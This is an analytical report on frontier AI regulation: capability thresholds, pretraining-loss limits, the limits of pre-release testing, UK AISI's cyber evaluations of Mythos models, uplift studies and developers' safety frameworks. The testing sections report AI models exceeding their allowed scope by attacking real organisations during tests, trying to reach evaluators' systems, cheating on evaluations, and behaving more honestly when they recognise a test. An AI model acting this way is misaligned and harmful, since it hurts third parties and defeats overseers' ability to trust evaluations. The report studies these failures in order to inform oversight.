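Harder tests postpone the problem. The evaluation organisation METR compares models with skilled people on long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and that models now usually match or beat the people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. An authority would have to replace its tests regularly and decide each time what score on the new test matched the old threshold.

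A relative definition avoids this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition changes as the field advances, but it makes a developer's status depend on its competitors. A model would also drop out of the category once it fell more than a year behind, even though it could still do everything that had made it dangerous. The definition works for deciding which companies need the closest outside scrutiny. It is less suitable for a danger such as help with biological weapons, which does not shrink when a more capable model appears.

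### Company revenue or spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than individual models. A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. The spending total would include experiments, reinforcement learning and models that never go on sale, which a compute count for a single released model can miss. A company would also find it harder to escape regulation by splitting its work into several smaller training runs.

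Several risks arise from how a company operates. Its security determines whether someone can steal a model's weights, and its managers decide how staff use unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues give similar reasons for auditing whole organisations, since a model can cause harm without reaching customers.

California combines the two approaches. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and lawmakers later raised it.

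Revenue is a poor proxy for danger because a well-funded laboratory can spend billions on research before it sells anything, and a large software company can earn billions without training a frontier model. Research spending is a better proxy, though accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research. Anthropic's proposal for federal law accepts either measure, but only for companies that have also passed 10^25 FLOP.

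Regulators still need that compute condition in some form, because a company test alone doesn't identify which of a company's many models require attention. As training costs fall, a dangerous model also becomes more likely to come from a company too small for any financial test to cover.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text, and the loss is the size of its errors. If p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

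loss = −(average of ln p)

and perplexity, which expresses the same information on another scale, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. At one half, its perplexity would be 2 and its loss 0.69. Lower is better.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not go past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. These limits would be voluntary and would not determine which companies a law covers, though a law could use the same number. Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if the compute stays the same. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity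 As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred loss for this reason.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a given loss does not correspond to any particular danger, the measure does not capture progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is fairly easy to solve, because a third party could test every company's models on one shared dataset.

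OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on part of its computer code that it had kept out of training. METR researchers fitted straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

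The implications for AI progress in general are uncertain. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the change may be an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line reflects one company catching up, and it would be a mistake to extend it far into the future.

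Broader measures of capability did not show the same break. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they benefit from generating several tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let it write a long answer.

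Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data and released Anthropic's own curve, but argued against relying on loss as a limit. The main evidence comes from setting OpenAI's losses beside capability scores. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal reports these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
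|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. The difference came mainly from large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss roughly indicates a model's minimum capability, but not its maximum.

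OpenAI's longer record supports this. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A limit on pretraining set slightly below GPT-4's loss might have allowed most of that progress.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that can never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training method was an honest choice or an attempt to evade the limit.

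A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

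Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be better than none. They see its omission of later training as a reason to add other limits, and expect that companies could amend the standard as problems appeared. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit kept companies from using them. Capability could then jump if someone leaked the methods or a company broke the agreement. They also find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could already turn existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, in which case the limit would come too late.

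In addition to loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a fully trained model's capability score, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. These measures would be much more informative about a finished model than its training compute is. But the capability score and the monitoring test both require a trained model, so a law that has to cover developers before their models are trained would still need to identify them by compute or company size.

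## What testing before release can and cannot show

A regulator can use compute or company size to choose which models to examine, but someone has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous. A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt, with a better prompt, or after an update.

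### One evaluation from start to finish

In April 2026 UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which gives enough detail to follow most of the steps in its tests of the Anthropic model whose abilities persuaded Amodei to ask for binding rules.

The tester first has to choose a threat and specify who is attacking what, and with how much help, because "cyberattack" is too broad to test. In the main scenario here, the attacker already has access to a company's internal network and directs the model to take over that network.

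Evaluators next turn the threat into tasks with checkable outcomes. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. UK AISI has a large set of these challenges, from beginner to expert level. Each tests a single skill, but a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover.

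Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They give the model suitable tools and a large budget of tokens to think and act with. They also usually want a version without safeguards, since refusals would hide the ability they are looking for. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder challenges and 100 million for each attempt at a range. It did not find the model's limit on the range, because results were still improving when the budget ran out, and the institute expected more tokens to improve them further.

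Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

These scores mean little without a comparison with people. UK AISI estimated that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which gives an idea of how much skilled labour the model could replace. That comparison suits tasks the model does alone. When a person does the work and the model only advises, testers have to measure uplift, which is the difference in performance between people who have the model and similar people who lack it.

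The next step is to test the safeguards separately, and the last is to judge the remaining risk. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access. The institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its test ranges had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

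Deciding whether to release a model also requires facts that no test of the model provides, such as how many people would try such an attack and how many networks are that weakly defended. Suppose, for illustration, that the filters stop 99% of attempts and the model succeeds in 30% of the rest. About three attempts in every thousand would then succeed. But an attacker who finds a way past the filters can reuse it and tell others, so the success rate may soon rise.

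### Ability, safeguards and conduct

Testers hope a model will refuse when they are testing its safeguards, but a refusal spoils the measurement when they want to know what the model can do.

In a safeguard test, testers attack the service as customers will receive it, with its filters on. The most useful findings are how much time and skill it takes to get a dangerous answer and whether the same method works on other requests. Testers also need to count the harmless requests that the filters block, since a developer could make any filter look strong by blocking nearly everything.

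Tests of conduct examine what a model does without being told to. UK AISI, for example, simulates a developer using a model for safety research and checks whether the model sabotages the work. In a collaboration with Anthropic, AISI ran these simulations on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

A test of ability sometimes reveals conduct by accident. In July 2026 UK AISI was running capture-the-flag challenges on several models, with internet access deliberately left on. In 9 of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The news site Forkast reports that across 122 runs with seven models, UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Scoring only whether the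 models found the flag would not have revealed any of these actions.

Testing a dangerous model can also cause some of the harm it is meant to prevent, and the testers may not notice until months later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into the systems of real outside organisations during tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million.

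### Two studies of novices in biology

A central question for biological weapons is whether a model helps people without laboratory training. Two studies from February 2026 gave quite different impressions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems solved at a computer to more than 17%, from about 5% for a group with only the ordinary internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the average score rose from 5% to 28%. The one exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups did about equally well.

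The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request. Together, the tasks modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence.

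Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

With nine successes in all, the trial could detect only a very large effect, so it does not prove that the models gave no help. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though again with a wide range that included no benefit.

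The trial is still a better guide than a computer-based test to what a novice could do with a mid-2025 model, because making a virus takes manual skill that a computer-based test doesn't measure. It is less informative about later models, or about trained biologists who need help with one difficult step. Computer-based tests are faster and can detect smaller differences, but good answers may not translate into good laboratory work.

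Methods for uplift studies are still unsettled. NIST, the Commerce Department institute that houses CAISI, announced a first public draft of American guidance on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced an earlier draft on automated tests, acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

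### Why a failure proves less than a success

A single success settles whether a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. Failures have to accumulate before they mean much. If each attempt has a probability p of success, independent of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n

For an ability that appears in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts will miss it entirely with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

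Testers can turn the formula round and ask how high p could be after a run of failures. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So p is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This estimate is a little too high for very small n, so the first row below uses the exact formula.

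| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Successes in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column shows the problem for a widely used model. Testers attempt a hard task tens or hundreds of times, while users could attempt it far more often. The figures are upper limits and the true rate may be zero, but testers can't tell from these results whether it is zero or high enough to matter. They also can't simply run more attempts when the task is long, because a thousand attempts at one of UK AISI's ranges, at up to 100 million tokens each, could use 100 billion tokens.

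How much a low success rate matters depends on the threat. A hacker can run the same attack repeatedly and see at once whether each attempt worked. At a 1% success rate, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone following bad advice in a laboratory may lose weeks on each failure and never learn which step was wrong, so an unreliable model is much less useful to them.

The formula also assumes that the tester's attempts resemble those of future users. Attackers share prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. A prompt that no tester thought of could succeed nearly every time, and even 10,000 attempts with other prompts would not reveal this.

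Small samples also make success rates imprecise. Three complete attacks in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. NIST notes that some reports of benchmark results omit even basic expressions of uncertainty such as error bars. NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. The 73% for Mythos Preview is its success rate on a fixed set of challenges. An estimate for expert-level hacking tasks in general would have a wider margin of error, because the institute's challenges are only a sample of those tasks.

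A model can also fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete UK AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which was designed to test attacks on the technology that runs industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so UK AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at industrial attacks.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

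About a month later, a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview did complete Cooling Tower. AISI had received it after publishing its first results. The snapshot finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to figures quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger April version that Anthropic gave to its outside partners. UK AISI's first test probably used the early version, in which case its published results understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using. Developers often keep training a model while others test it, so a result is hard to rely on unless the developer confirms which version it applies to and repeats the important tests on the final one.

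A developer loses sales while a finished model waits, so testers cannot easily get more time. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory, nearly twice the 30 days of early access that the June 2026 executive order envisages, and published almost six months after the last session. Testers working to a launch date have to rely mostly on automated tasks and expert probing. Slower trials are still worth running because they show how far the quick tests can be trusted, but their results apply to an earlier generation of models.

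A model's abilities can also grow after release without any change to its weights. For example, UK AISI did not test Mythos Preview at the level of use a customer gets by paying for more than 100 million tokens.

Cyber tests are becoming too easy for models, as MMLU did. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute is therefore building cyber ranges with active monitoring and incident response.

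### Models that recognise a test

Frontier models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-deployment work, in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 usually considered that it might be in a test of its conduct. Suspicion alone does not invalidate a result, but the result can mislead if the model then behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

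One small experiment suggests that some models now behave more honestly when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post written after a couple of days' work, describes a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. If they hold more widely, a model that recognises a test could look much more honest than it is.

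Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. UK AISI recreated the July incident in simulation to investigate it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage.

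Testers can't correct for a model's ability to recognize tests by assuming that every model behaves a little worse in real life; they have to measure the effect for each model. Anthropic examines models' internal activity for signs that they are treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, up from between 32% and 36% for three recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot know how far to discount a good score.

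The problem is most serious for tests of conduct. A model that recognised a test of ability could mislead the testers only by failing deliberately, and a success would still show that it had the ability. But good conduct in a test is also what testers would see from a model that behaved well only under observation.

Dishonesty can also distort ability scores. AISI has looked for models cheating in its evaluations and treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss cases. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

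### Who does the testing

Developers run most tests themselves but also hire or invite private evaluators. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), for example, lists METR's report on Mythos 5.2 as part of Anthropic's system card. Other firms build the tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks made through a partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

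Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can influence when an outside assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run or on evaluators they choose. This is an overstatement, since two governments also test frontier models, but both have largely depended on companies' cooperation.

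UK AISI was founded in 2023 and has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It publishes many of its findings, so outsiders can check its reasoning and see what it did not test.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, has tested more than it has made public. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which could help when the details of a realistic threat are secret.

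CAISI has since become weaker. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a body that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the link might bring the centre more influence and money.

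In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). An American official explained the request by saying that the companies are American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The request evidently did not end British testing, because UK AISI examined Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But it put UK AISI, which is better funded and publishes more, behind an American institute that had stopped publishing, and any delay in the American tests would leave less time for the British ones.

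Few other governments could fill the gap. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation.

### What a pass can justify

A pass shows only that a particular version of a model, with certain tools and a certain token budget, did not do certain tasks in a certain number of attempts. Brundage and colleagues want every assessment to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A new version, a large increase in the token budget or the removal of a filter should trigger new tests.

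Passing a test of ability is most reassuring when skilled testers remove the safeguards, put great effort into elicitation and still find the model far from completing even the early steps. The developer can then release the model without relying much on filters or on its good behaviour. A model that completes 22 of 32 steps but never finishes warrants much less confidence, since a modest improvement might let it finish.

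If a model has a dangerous ability and passes testing only because its safeguards held, the result can justify offering it through a service that the developer monitors and can shut down, but not publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. If a model often suspects it is being tested, good behavior in tests is a reason to continue with limited permissions and close monitoring, but weak evidence that the model would behave as well without monitoring.

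## How developers decide whether to release a model

Once testing is over, the developer still has to choose who gets the model and in what form. People often describe this as a choice between open and closed, but there are several options in between. Irene Solaiman, an AI policy researcher, set them out as a gradient in 2023. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarise it as running from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and API access to downloadable weights and full openness, with a trade-off between control and openness at each point. In practice, developers of frontier models choose among five forms:

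| Form of release | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No release | The developer's own staff | The largest GPT-2 model in February 2019 |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has approved | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Served access with filters | The public, except on blocked subjects | Claude Fable 5 |
| General access | The public, with ordinary refusals and usage rules | ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 |
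| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | Llama 3.1 405B |

A developer can use more than one form of release at once. Under tiered access, the capabilities available to users depend on who they are, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Toh and Jain want regulators or an independent body, rather than developers, to run a system with three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. A model would go in the highest tier indicated by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, or its purpose and safety record. A company therefore could not put a powerful model in the lowest tier by selling it as a school tutor. Models in the top tier could not have open weights. One reason is that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. A regulator can thus learn little about modified copies from a good test result for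 the original model.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fluent text. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. In February it published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI and several outside research groups studied how people might misuse the model and whether software could detect text it had generated.

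In August, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though outside researchers had shown that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

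The lack of misuse could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, since the graduates' copy was available for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The copy also showed that a developer can withhold an ability only until someone else reproduces it, which took about six months in this case.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and could not withdraw any of them because it had published the weights. Later developers have mostly served the full model to a few organisations first, so they can stop serving it if something goes wrong.

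### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI improvised its decisions about GPT-2. With a safety framework, a developer tries to settle such decisions in advance by publishing a rule that if a model reaches a given capability threshold, the company must have specified safeguards in place. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months.

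The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy gives no number for "significantly".

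The next step is to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. The policy names no particular test or pass mark, because Anthropic found that fixed tests went out of date. In explaining its February rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. When the evidence is this unclear, Anthropic applies the safeguards as a precaution, as it first did in May 2025.

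The required safeguards, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, are meant to prevent misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026), a page recording changes to the policy, describes a plan from 2024 in which a small, cheap model would scan conversations afterwards and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Staff would update the filters when someone found a way around them. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report ways around the filters and limits which employees can access the weights. The industry-wide standard, which Anthropic expects to meet, calls for a strong argument that neither use of the product nor theft of the weights makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

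At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft a report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then send the decision to the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust don't normally have to approve it, but both must if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

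Trusted customers can also get an exemption from the classifiers. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need one for its ordinary work. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting. It plans to keep ASL-3 whatever its rivals do, but competition matters more at the higher thresholds, where the safeguards cost more and may be beyond any single company.

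### Who decides, and what a rival can change

At OpenAI, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

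The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal governance body to approve the safety argument before general release. All three developers therefore leave the decision to their own employees or board members. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers in some cases, but they can only comment.

The three also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 revision that whether it follows its own rules may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

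Anthropic's promises about "highly capable" models become stricter in two situations. These models are roughly those able to replace its whole research staff or greatly speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

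Neither of Anthropic's promises applies if one careless competitor is close behind, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and not all of its competitors would have strong protections. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but no written rule would require it to. A company has the most reason to take a risk in this situation. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to announce publicly when it relaxes its standard, whereas outsiders would have to learn from Anthropic's risk reports why its stricter promise had not taken effect.

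### Claude Mythos Preview and Astra

The best-known restricted release of 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April because its staff judged the model too dangerous for general release. The decision did not follow from a capability threshold. The July version of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, and none appears in the company's list of changes since February.

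Anthropic reported that the model found thousands of flaws, and UK AISI observed it carry out simulated network takeovers. The model also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

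The delay was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, and to give Anthropic time to develop filters, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model. About two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a government order soon interrupted both releases.

The second aim was more clearly met, because a filtered public version did follow. It is harder to judge how much the head start helped defenders. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone writes a repair and they install it, and two months is a short time to repair thousands of flaws. Restricting access also had a drawback, since a small hospital or software company outside the programme could not use the model to check its own systems.

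OpenAI reached a similar arrangement through its written rules, which do cover cyberattacks. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level and that it could not rule this out. It expanded its tests and paused some internal activities, according to ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, given suitable tools and access, find new flaws and break into many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

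OpenAI planned to release the model broadly even though it had reached Critical, while reserving its strongest cyber abilities for a limited group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Only OpenAI had a threshold for cyberattacks, but both companies chose tiered access. The threshold clearly gave OpenAI a public standard to report against, even before it was sure that the model had crossed it.

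### Grades for twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded how much the frameworks of 12 companies commit them to do, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

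The criteria fall into four groups. The table gives the median score in each group and the "peer ceiling", the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best practices found among the 12 companies.

| Group | What the companies should do | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Look for known and unknown dangers and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
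| Risk analysis and evaluation | State how much risk is acceptable and turn it into measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Specify safeguards and check that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Say who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

Across all four groups the ceiling was 54%, three times the median, so a company could improve its framework a great deal without inventing new practices. The gap was widest in governance, even though other industries have long-established practices to copy. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

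Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and these low scores matter most for release decisions. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would be measured, and most hedged their commitments to important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". As a result, outsiders can't easily predict what a company will do or check afterwards whether it kept its word.

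Stelling and colleagues work, or worked, at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger AI risk management, and they based their criteria on an earlier proposal by one of them. They graded what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes. They also accept that a young industry may naturally score lower than one with decades of practice. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are, but they show how much discretion its rules leave. Anthropic's score applies to a policy that it replaced two months later.

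### The commitment Anthropic removed

The main objection to these frameworks is that a company can rewrite its own rules when they become expensive to follow. This matters more under California's law, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its published framework but lets the developer choose what to put in it.

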